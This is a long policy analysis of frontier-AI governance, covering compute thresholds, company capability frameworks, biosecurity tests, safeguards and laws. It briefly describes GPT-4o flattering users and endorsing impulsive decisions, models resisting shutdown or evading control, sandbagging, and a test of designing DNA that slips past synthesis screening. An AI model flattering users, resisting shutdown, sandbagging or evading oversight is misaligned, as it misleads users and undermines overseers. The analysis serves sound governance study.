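A developer can also save compute by training a small model on the outputs of a large one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained several smaller models released by other companies on about 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions generated with its large R1 model. One of the smaller models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for school students. When DeepSeek trained the same base model directly with reinforcement learning, it solved 47.0%.

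The extra training took very little compute. Alibaba had trained the 32-billion-parameter base model on about 18 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 3.5 × 10^24 operations. Even if every example had been 10,000 tokens long and DeepSeek had gone through them all twice, the distillation would have added only 3 × 10^21 operations:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.6 × 10^10) ≈ 3 × 10^21

This is less than a thousandth of the compute in the base model. It equals about 5,500 hours on a single A100 at half its peak speed, which costs thousands of dollars to rent. On these figures, DeepSeek's small models would have fallen far below the $5 million threshold in the distillation clause that New York dropped.

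The EU's broader count does not help much either. It includes the compute used to generate the examples, but R1 could produce eight billion tokens with only about 6 × 10^20 operations. The count leaves out R1's own training, which is where the ability came from.

A distilled model is usually somewhat less capable than its parent. R1 itself scored 79.8% on the same examination. A regulator who has studied the parent will have some idea of what the distilled models can do, but the parent's developer may not control who makes them. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A company that distils a model this way can copy its skills without copying its training to refuse dangerous requests.

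### Compute spent when the model is used

A user can often get more ability out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or make more attempts. The computation this uses is called inference compute, and training totals don't include it.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave a DeepSeek coding model a set of real software faults to repair. It repaired 15.9% of them with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, it produced at least one working repair for 56%, while the best system at the time repaired 43% with a single attempt. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, compared extra inference with a larger model for the same total compute. Extra inference let a small model outperform one 14 times its size on problems the small model could sometimes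 solve, but more training worked better on the hardest problems.

More inference compute amplifies abilities that a model already has to some degree, but it is a poorer substitute for training on tasks where the model almost always fails. Models may already have some ability at many dangerous tasks, including breaking into computer systems.

Adding inference to the legal count would not solve this. Suppose a model has 40 billion active parameters and took 3.6 × 10^24 operations to train. If a customer has it generate 100 million tokens for one project, that takes about 8 × 10^18 operations, roughly two-millionths of the training compute. The result might be far better than a single short answer would have given, but the total would barely change. The developer also cannot know before release how much compute each customer will use.

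The amount of inference customers can buy is growing quickly. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Data Insights* that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while overall computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. A model's abilities at release may therefore understate what users can do with it a year later, even though its training compute has not changed.

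Some researchers would measure the result of training instead of the compute used. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies pace their work with limits based partly on pretraining loss, the model's error in predicting text. Loss would reflect some of the efficiency gains that a count of operations misses, because a better training method reaches a lower loss with the same compute. However, Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

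### Biology models

A specialised model can be powerful in its own field with little compute because it does not have to learn everything else. Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute in California, has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion DNA letters instead of ordinary text. By the usual formula, its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, which is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold and about one forty-fifth of the American one.

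In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses do not infect people, and Evo 2's developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. Still, the experiment showed that a model far below every general compute threshold could help design a working virus.

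President Biden's order dealt with this by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 would have exceeded it more than twentyfold. The order is no longer in force, and the current state laws have no equivalent threshold.

Lowering the general threshold would not cover these models, because the state laws and the AI Act's extra duties apply only to general-purpose models. A model that reads and writes DNA could be trained with more than 10^26 operations and still not be covered.

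A special biology threshold would also produce false alarms. ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, used about 10^24 operations, and its developers used it to design a new fluorescent protein, a common laboratory tool. Regulators cannot tell that kind of work from pathogen design by measuring compute. Biology models usually need a skilled user, which limits who could misuse them, but a language-model agent that can run them for a novice weakens that protection.

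### Harmless models above the threshold

Compute thresholds also cover more models every year, whether or not those models are dangerous. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models from 12 developers that it believed were above 10^25 operations. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Cottier and Owen, Epoch AI, 2025) projects about ten notable models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26.

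McCandlish's disclosure casts some doubt on these numbers. Outsiders usually have to estimate a model's compute from its price, its performance or its developer's hardware. If Anthropic gets more from each operation than its competitors do, an estimate based on performance will overstate its models' compute. Some models that outsiders place above 10^26 operations may be below it.

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of models above a compute threshold that are harmless, but efficiency gains will probably increase that share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, the leading model when it came out in March 2023. If training efficiency triples each year, a developer could match GPT-4 three years later with about 8 × 10^23 operations. The EU's threshold covers a model trained with as much compute as GPT-4 but not the newer one, although both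 have the same abilities. The threshold therefore covers a harmless model if those abilities are no longer a serious concern, or misses a dangerous one if they still are.

The developer of an outdated model can contest its classification in the EU, but not in California.

### Hooker's critique and the first-filter reply

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, covers many of these problems in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that compute thresholds as governments have written them are likely to fail to reduce risk. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. By the usual formula, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations and training Llama took about 7 × 10^23,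 less than a fifth as many.

Hooker also disputes that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. When the White House chose 10^26, no released model had reached it, so there was no record of harm from such models to justify the number. She recommends thresholds that change as the field does and measures of risk that do not depend on compute alone.

Heim and Koessler accept much of this, but reply that compute should only be a first filter before testing, so it matters little that compute predicts particular abilities badly. A filter only has to be easy to apply, available early and right often enough to keep the testers' work manageable.

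When a compute threshold serves as a first filter, later tests can correct its mistakes only for models above it. Developers of harmless models above the threshold can run the tests, show the results and drop the extra safeguards, losing some time and money. Nobody has to test dangerous models below the threshold, so the later stages never correct the mistake of leaving them out. Regulators should therefore set the threshold low, even though it will then catch many harmless models.

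A rule with a compute threshold also needs another way to cover models below it. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP on other evidence, so compute works roughly as a first filter, though an imperfect one. A developer below the threshold has no duty to notify the Commission, which has to learn about the model from the scientific panel, public tests or the model's use. That is much easier after release. The models that broke into Hugging Face included one that OpenAI had not released, so a system that waits for public evidence could have missed it.

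The American state laws use training compute as the only test of whether a model is a frontier model. A model trained with less than 10^26 operations does not qualify, whatever its test results. Hooker's criticism therefore applies directly to these laws as they stand, and Heim and Koessler's defence does not.

### The dispute over 10^25

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the compute threshold of 10^26 a starting point. IT之家 reports that since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 for models from large AI developers. McCandlish says regulators should also look at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

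By the first-filter argument, the lower number is an improvement because it would cover models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. These probably include many of the Claude models that McCandlish described. The restriction to large developers would exempt universities and start-ups.

One serious objection to a lower threshold is that it would cover more harmless models, and SB 53 has no procedure for exempting them. A threshold ten times more sensitive would be easier to defend if developers could rebut their classification, as they can in the EU. The other serious objection concerns motive. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", or shaping rules to hurt competitors. A duty that a rich company can easily afford may burden a poorer one more. But a threshold that applies only to large developers limits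 this effect, and if McCandlish is right about Anthropic's efficiency, much of the added burden would fall on Anthropic itself.

A threshold of 10^25 would still do little about the other misses. DeepSeek's distilled models and Evo 2 are below it, and it does not count compute used for inference. It would mainly catch efficient general-purpose models from large companies, and only for a while. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in about 25 months, so by early 2029 a threshold of 10^25 would miss the same abilities that 10^26 misses now.

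## How lists of dangerous capabilities are written

The number of operations used to train a model can show that it deserves attention, but not what it might be dangerous for. Most leading AI companies therefore also keep a list of dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and set a level for each at which the model needs stronger safeguards.

Lists of dangerous capabilities go back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues from several AI companies, universities and research groups. They proposed that developers test models for abilities that could cause extreme harm, and listed nine, including hacking, deception, persuasion, acquiring weapons and developing other AI systems. A developer would treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities were enough to cause extreme harm if someone misused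 it or it behaved in ways nobody intended. Testers would not have to predict who would misuse the model.

Anthropic adopted the first company policy of this kind in September 2023, using a concept from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with such a policy.

### How an ability gets onto a list

OpenAI publishes the criteria it uses. They belong to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose second version, dated 15 April 2025, appears to be the latest. An ability becomes a "Tracked Category", with levels and safeguards of its own, only if it meets all five criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. In substance they are:

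- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a path from the ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm would be on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** people could not already cause the harm at the same scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
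- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could undo it.

OpenAI considers help with biological and chemical weapons to meet all five of its criteria for a Tracked Category. A model's advice could help someone start an outbreak, and testers can measure how good that advice is by giving the model virology problems. An outbreak could kill thousands, few people could have caused one with the tools available in 2021, and nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading. The other two Tracked Categories are hacking and AI self-improvement.

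Abilities that don't meet all the criteria for OpenAI's main list may become "Research Categories", for which the company is still developing threat scenarios and tests. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, these include nuclear and radiological weapons, long-range autonomy, and "sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming on a test). The harm from nuclear weapons is plainly severe enough to qualify, so they must fail some other criterion.

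The measurability criterion is the most debatable of the five. It stops a company from promising to act at a capability level it can't detect. But it also lets an ability stay off the list because nobody knows how to test for it, no matter how much harm that ability could do.

In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026), Google DeepMind traces the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm. It then sets each "Critical Capability Level" at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause that harm. This resembles the procedure that Koessler and colleagues recommend, except that Google does not begin with a published figure for how much risk is acceptable.

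### From a threat scenario to a written level

An entry on a list begins with a threat scenario, which describes who might use the model and for what. In the usual scenario for biology, someone with a science degree and no weapons experience wants to kill many people but doesn't know how. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists biological misuse as one of seven kinds of malicious activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

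To turn the scenario into a level, a company has to specify the attacker, the weapon and the amount of help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower level, CB-1, if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain such weapons and use them. The weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic damage but need not be new.

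The higher level, CB-2, covers novel weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop such a weapon. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

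OpenAI and Google DeepMind start from similar scenarios but draw the levels differently:

| Policy | Lower biological level | Higher biological level | Baseline for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | CB-1: significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds in making or obtaining known weapons | CB-2: replaces the rare experts a well-funded team would need for a novel weapon | For CB-2, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
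| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | High: meaningful help for novices in creating known threats | Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process without people | For High, the tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Tracked: help for attackers with low to medium resources, creating a material risk of significant but not severe harm | Critical: help for the same attackers, adding expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |

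Google's two levels differ in the amount of harm, while the other companies' levels differ mainly in the attacker's skill and the novelty of the weapon. This makes Google's critical level, "additional expected harm at severe scale", close to what Koessler and colleagues call a risk threshold. Suppose a model raises each attacker's chance of success from 1% to 2%. With five would-be attackers, that adds 0.05 expected successful attacks, and with 500 it adds five. The model's ability is the same in both cases, so Google must estimate how many people would try before it can apply its level.

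The baselines matter because models improve in small steps. If each new model made an attacker 20% more likely to succeed than the last, a company that compared each model only with its predecessor would never see a large change. After ten models, the attacker's chances would have risen sixfold. A fixed baseline shows the whole increase, though it gets harder to test against as fewer people remember how to work without AI.

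None of the three policies gives a number for "significant", "meaningful" or "severe" in the wording of the level. Company staff must decide what counts, and they can also change the wording. In March 2025, Anthropic's higher level concerned weapons programs run by moderately resourced states. Anthropic last revised the level for novel weapons in May 2026 and said the change was meant to follow the threat more closely.

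The companies agree less about hacking. OpenAI's High level covers a model that can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful software flaws. Google's level depends on the expected harm from high-impact cyberattacks. Anthropic's policy has no separate level for hacking, although the company tests for the ability and restricts it in practice.

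### The tests that stand in for a weapon

To see whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers measure parts of the work, or harmless tasks that need similar skills, because no company can ask volunteers to make a real weapon.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its report on the model's tests, describes three kinds of biological test. In red teaming, experts question the model to find out how useful its advice would be. In an uplift trial, one group does a task with the model's help and another without it, and the uplift is the difference between their scores. Anthropic ran two uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic scenario. The remaining tests are automated.

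The automated tests cover several steps towards a known weapon. *SecureBio*, a page of notes on the biosecurity organization of that name that helped build the tests, describes three of them. In one, the model must plan the complex process of acquiring a pathogen from beginning to end. Another consists of multiple-choice virology questions. In the third, the model must design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus but get past the checks that gene-synthesis companies run on their orders.

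To test for skills relevant to novel weapons, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 two tasks that resemble ordinary research. The model had to model and design RNA sequences, and predict which altered protein shells of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, would still package genetic material properly. A model that does well at these tasks has some of the skill a weapons designer would need, but neither task involves a weapon.

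Each test leaves out part of the threat scenario. A novice with a perfect written protocol may still contaminate the cultures, and someone who succeeds at every step separately may fail to carry out all of them in order. These gaps could make a model look more dangerous than it is, while weak elicitation could make it look less dangerous.

### What companies do when tests cannot settle the matter

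Low scores on these tests are more informative than high ones. A model that cannot answer questions any virologist could is very unlikely to be able to guide a novice through the work. But a model with high scores may know the textbook answers and still be unable to spot a beginner's mistake in the lab. So as models improve, a company reaches a point where it can neither rule out nor show that its model has reached the level.

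Anthropic's original policy relied on tests the company specified in advance. It dropped this approach in October 2024 because fixed tests could miss emerging risks or trigger safeguards too early, and because its most accurate tests kept changing. From then on, the company had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025 allowed ordinary safeguards only if a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from every threshold.

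That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. In one of its trials, volunteers had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the model's system card, those with only basic internet resources scored about 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored about 63%. Drafting a good plan is not the same as acquiring a weapon, so the trial did not show that Opus 4 had reached the level, but the difference was large enough that Anthropic could not rule it out. The company released the model with its stronger "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) protections and called this "a precautionary decision".

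OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and operates software for its user. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for its High level anyway. It had explained in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how people might make biological weapons, and that it preferred to act early because the stakes were so high.

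Both companies restricted a useful product because of a danger nobody had demonstrated, which is the obvious objection to their decisions. In its 2025 report on the new safeguards, Anthropic itself described the possibility of AI helping individuals get such weapons as "not yet empirically established". The argument for acting anyway is that the most direct evidence would be an attack, and that a company can later loosen an unnecessary filter but nobody can reverse an outbreak. This argument is strongest when the safeguards are narrow and cheap, and it weakens as they block more legitimate research.

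Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Anthropic was acting as though its models had crossed the lower level. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below the higher level, CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

In 2025 Anthropic treated Opus 4 as if it had reached the level because the case was unclear, but in 2026 it judged Mythos 5, also an unclear case, to be below the level. The current policy permits the 2026 judgment because it requires Anthropic to explain whether it believes a model has crossed a level and no longer requires the model to be "sufficiently far away". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on the risk assessment.

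External reviewers of the next model, Mythos 5.1, agreed with Anthropic that it was probably below CB-2, but criticised how the company reached that conclusion. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) points out that the decision depended heavily on the opinions of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. The reviewers also suspected weak elicitation in the RNA test. Anthropic gave the model one million tokens, worth about $50, while the human participants had two to three hours of specialist time. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources.

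The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although it had given outsiders access to assess other kinds of risk. A judgment by a few experts may well be correct, but other people cannot repeat it as they could an automated test. Independent experts given the same evidence could at least check whether they reach the same conclusion.

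### What happens once a model reaches a level

At the lower level, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as those it introduced in 2025. These protections include classifiers, which are separate AI models that detect and block weapons-related content in conversations. Trusted users, such as vetted researchers, can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and takes measures to prevent theft of the model.

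At the higher level, Anthropic would extend protections at least as strong to more kinds of use. It would also identify the most worrying paths to an attack and advise policymakers on how to detect them. Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do more than this, with security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model. But since version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026, it has separated such recommendations from its own plans, and it does not promise to follow them if its competitors do not.

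In biology, OpenAI's High level requires security controls and, before a model's public release, safeguards against misuse. In hacking, the level also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour during large-scale internal use, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version. OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do at the Critical level.

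Google requires a "safety case", a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached a critical level. When judging that risk, Google may consider whether other companies already offer similarly capable models with weaker safeguards. If they do, releasing one more may add little risk. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful company sets the standard for the rest. This reasoning also weakens the effect of Google's fixed baseline, because Google measures the ability against a world without generative AI but can take existing AI models into account when deciding on a release.

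Anthropic's experience with Claude Fable 5 shows how much a safeguard can restrict harmless use. The company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because harmless and harmful biology can look alike, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It worried about capable attackers, including state weapons programs, who know how to pass off dangerous work as ordinary research. Users whose questions set off the classifier got an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms but kept them for fields such as virology and toxicology, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

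These restrictions were much stricter than one would expect from the lower level alone, even though Anthropic had judged that the higher level did not yet apply. The company's formal decision about CB-2 therefore made less practical difference than its policy's wording implies.

A safeguard can also fail after a company has made the right decision about the level. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were off for its contractors' conversations with its models from May 2025 to April 2026, some 133 million exchanges in all. This period began in the same month as the precautionary decision about Opus 4. Anthropic said it had fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

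### Lists in law

A company that writes its own list can revise it and decide whether a model has reached a level. If the list is in a law, a regulator or a court may have to make that decision, and the wording determines what someone has to prove. A law can list abilities, harms, or both.

**The EU Code of Practice.** The Code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way for developers to meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. Signing it is voluntary, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all done so. It names four risks that every signatory must assess:

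- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

These four are kinds of harm, but the Code also requires each company to define measurable "risk tiers" for each one in terms of what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

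These duties apply before anyone has proved that a model is dangerous. If the model has systemic risk under the Act, the company must examine all four risks, even if it expects to find nothing. A regulator who thinks the company has been too lenient can dispute where it drew the tiers or the evidence that the model is below them. Because companies must include a tier the model has not reached, they also have to write the next level before they need it. Anthropic had done the opposite in March 2025, when it dropped a promise to prepare the tests for each new safety level in advance, calling this unnecessarily complex.

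**California's SB 53.** The law combines harms with a list of things a model might do. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of the following:

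- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

Because both halves are necessary, a test result establishes a catastrophic risk only if somebody also connects the ability to a disaster of the required size. Under the list, a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon can qualify even if a person directs every step, but a model that helps a person carry out a cyberattack does not meet the hacking clause if that person actually supervises the model. OpenAI's and Google's cyber levels have no such condition.

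SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI foundation model. This exclusion works much like the companies' baselines. If a model only repeats a published protocol, the law does not count the resulting risk. The exclusion is harder to apply when the model helps by choosing the right protocol and correcting the user's mistakes.

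SB 53 lets companies set their own capability thresholds. A large developer must publish a framework describing the thresholds it uses to identify "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", and must follow it. California can enforce this by showing that the company broke its framework or made a materially false statement about it, without having to prove that a model can help make a weapon. Such a violation is much easier to prove than a dangerous capability, but it becomes harder to prove if the company's thresholds are vague.

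**Anthropic's draft federal bill.** In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among members of Congress. The draft uses the term "enumerated risk" for the dangers it covers. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026).

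The size of the harm is nearly the same as in SB 53, but the word "imminent" makes the case much harder to prove. Capability tests can show that a model would help an attacker, but not that anyone is about to attack. The two standards can lead to very different conclusions about the same models. In August 2026, Anthropic was acting as though its models had crossed its lower level for chemical and biological weapons, while rating the actual risk as low.

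The procedure adds to the Department of Commerce's burden. To block a model, the department would have to make a detailed case to a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, notes that the court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Critics object that the draft bill does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

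A demanding standard has some justification, because blocking a product is drastic and a government could use the power to punish a company it dislikes. Hashim himself thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's experience of a hostile administration. But a court could guard against such abuse without requiring imminence. If anyone can download a model, banning it once an attack is imminent is too late, because the government cannot recall the copies. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft's wording on overriding state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections.

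The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, has not passed Congress. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and also systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to a November 2026 article in *Reason*. Because the ban depends on a system's traits, the government would have to prove that a system had a listed trait, but not that anyone was likely to misuse it or that a disaster was imminent.

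Banning models for their traits alone makes it possible to act before there is any evidence of harm, which is the purpose of a ban on precursors. It also makes the bill's definition of each trait much more important. A harmless model with a listed ability would be illegal under a list of traits alone, but it does not pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because that definition also requires harm. The *Reason* article argues that the bill would criminalize AI systems already in use.

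## What the lists leave out, and the catch-all clauses meant to cover it

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of dangerous capabilities. Five months later Google DeepMind added a similar danger, "harmful manipulation", to its own list. The two companies sell similar products, so it is hard to see how both lists could have been right. Other dangers have emerged that were not on the lists. Some rules therefore contain catch-all clauses that cover models or dangers the rules do not name.

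### Persuasion on and off the lists

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a trial version from December 2023, tracked hacking, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. It also included a process for identifying "unknown unknowns". In the second version, persuasion was neither a Tracked Category nor a Research Category. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would instead deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (published rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations.

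OpenAI did not explain in the announcement which of its five criteria persuasion did not meet. It may have been the requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable, since opinions usually change gradually and can change back.

Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to the removal of persuasion and to the thinking behind it, arguing that defending only against dangers one can describe in detail is "doomed".

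Google's new level covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, explain that the level builds on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people. Axios reported in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) that the same update dealt with models that might try to stop people from shutting them down.

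In March 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) described how it tests for manipulation. Researchers record participants' attitudes on a topic, then randomly assign them to one of three groups. One group gets no help from an AI, one talks to a model explicitly told to steer them, and one talks to a model not explicitly told to do so. Afterwards they measure attitudes again and check whether behaviour has changed. They measure efficacy (whether the model changes people's minds) and propensity (how often it tries manipulative tactics).

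In May 2026, OpenAI brought harmful manipulation back as one of four risk categories in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote it to meet its obligations under California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice, and almost certainly included manipulation because the Code requires it. The other three categories each have three capability tiers, but manipulation has none, and OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory".

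OpenAI's stated reason for this is that many of the risks, such as influence operations, are easier to deal with by monitoring a model in use than by testing it before release. An influence operation may consist of thousands of individually innocent posts, and a company that can see all the accounts involved has a better chance of noticing it than a tester with one conversation. But monitoring doesn't help once anyone can download the model. Google's trials also suggest that a company can measure at least part of the ability before release.

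As of December 2026, neither company has fully settled the matter. Google still labels its level exploratory, and version 3.1 of its framework was still the newest in late September, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. But Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a separate, full assessment of manipulation, with testing by outsiders. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, after its Astra model came close to the Critical level for hacking.

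### What the revisions are evidence of

A list can lack a danger because nobody thought of it, or because somebody thought of it and left it out. The companies' revisions mostly point to the second reason. Shevlane and colleagues' 2023 list already included persuasion and situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it. Google set a tracked level for situational awareness and stealth in April 2026.

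So the companies were choosing among known dangers. They chose differently, and they don't always explain why. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the newsletter frontierrisk welcomes the new lower levels but says Google could better justify its choice of levels.

Governments revise their lists too. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the Chinese standards committee TC260, is the third edition in three years of an official classification of AI risks. In the preface, the committee explains that it updated the classification to keep up with the technology, and mentions automated cyberattacks and AI systems that improve themselves. Regular revision is sensible, but anyone relying on the current edition should expect it to be missing something that the next one will contain.

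### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, ten days after removing persuasion from its framework, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days.

OpenAI said that a new training reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the other rewards that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. But the results of the standard tests and a small user trial looked good, and none of its release tests measured flattery.

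A persuasion threshold would probably not have caught the problem, even if OpenAI had not dropped persuasion from its list ten days earlier. A persuasion test measures whether a model can change people's minds, and this model mostly agreed with what people already thought. The training made the model flatter people without being asked, but the update did not add a dangerous new ability, because any capable chatbot can flatter on request.

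The problem was therefore one of propensity, which capability thresholds are not meant to cover. OpenAI needed to test the model's ordinary behaviour and be willing to delay the release when its testers were uneasy. It later said it would treat such problems as reasons to block a launch.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

In January 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot built into the social network X, to turn ordinary photographs of real women and children into sexualised images without consent.

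The company lists and the American state laws were never meant to cover sexual abuse that badly harms many separate people. OpenAI's severity criterion and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk both require mass casualties or enormous damage, and such abuse does not meet either standard.

A list with a lower bar for harm could include realistic image editing, but nearly every good image model has that ability, and most people use it harmlessly. A threshold based on it would cover the whole industry and would not distinguish a company that blocks harmful requests from one that doesn't.

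The EU took a different route. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, added two entries to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. One concerns realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and the other concerns child sexual abuse material. A company may not put a system that produces such material on the market in either of two cases:

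- Producing it is the system's intended purpose.
- The system's design, training, capabilities or features make it a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

People who use a system break the rule only if they use it for the purpose of making such material.

The European Union states in the regulation's preamble that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate or alter images. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They might include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output.

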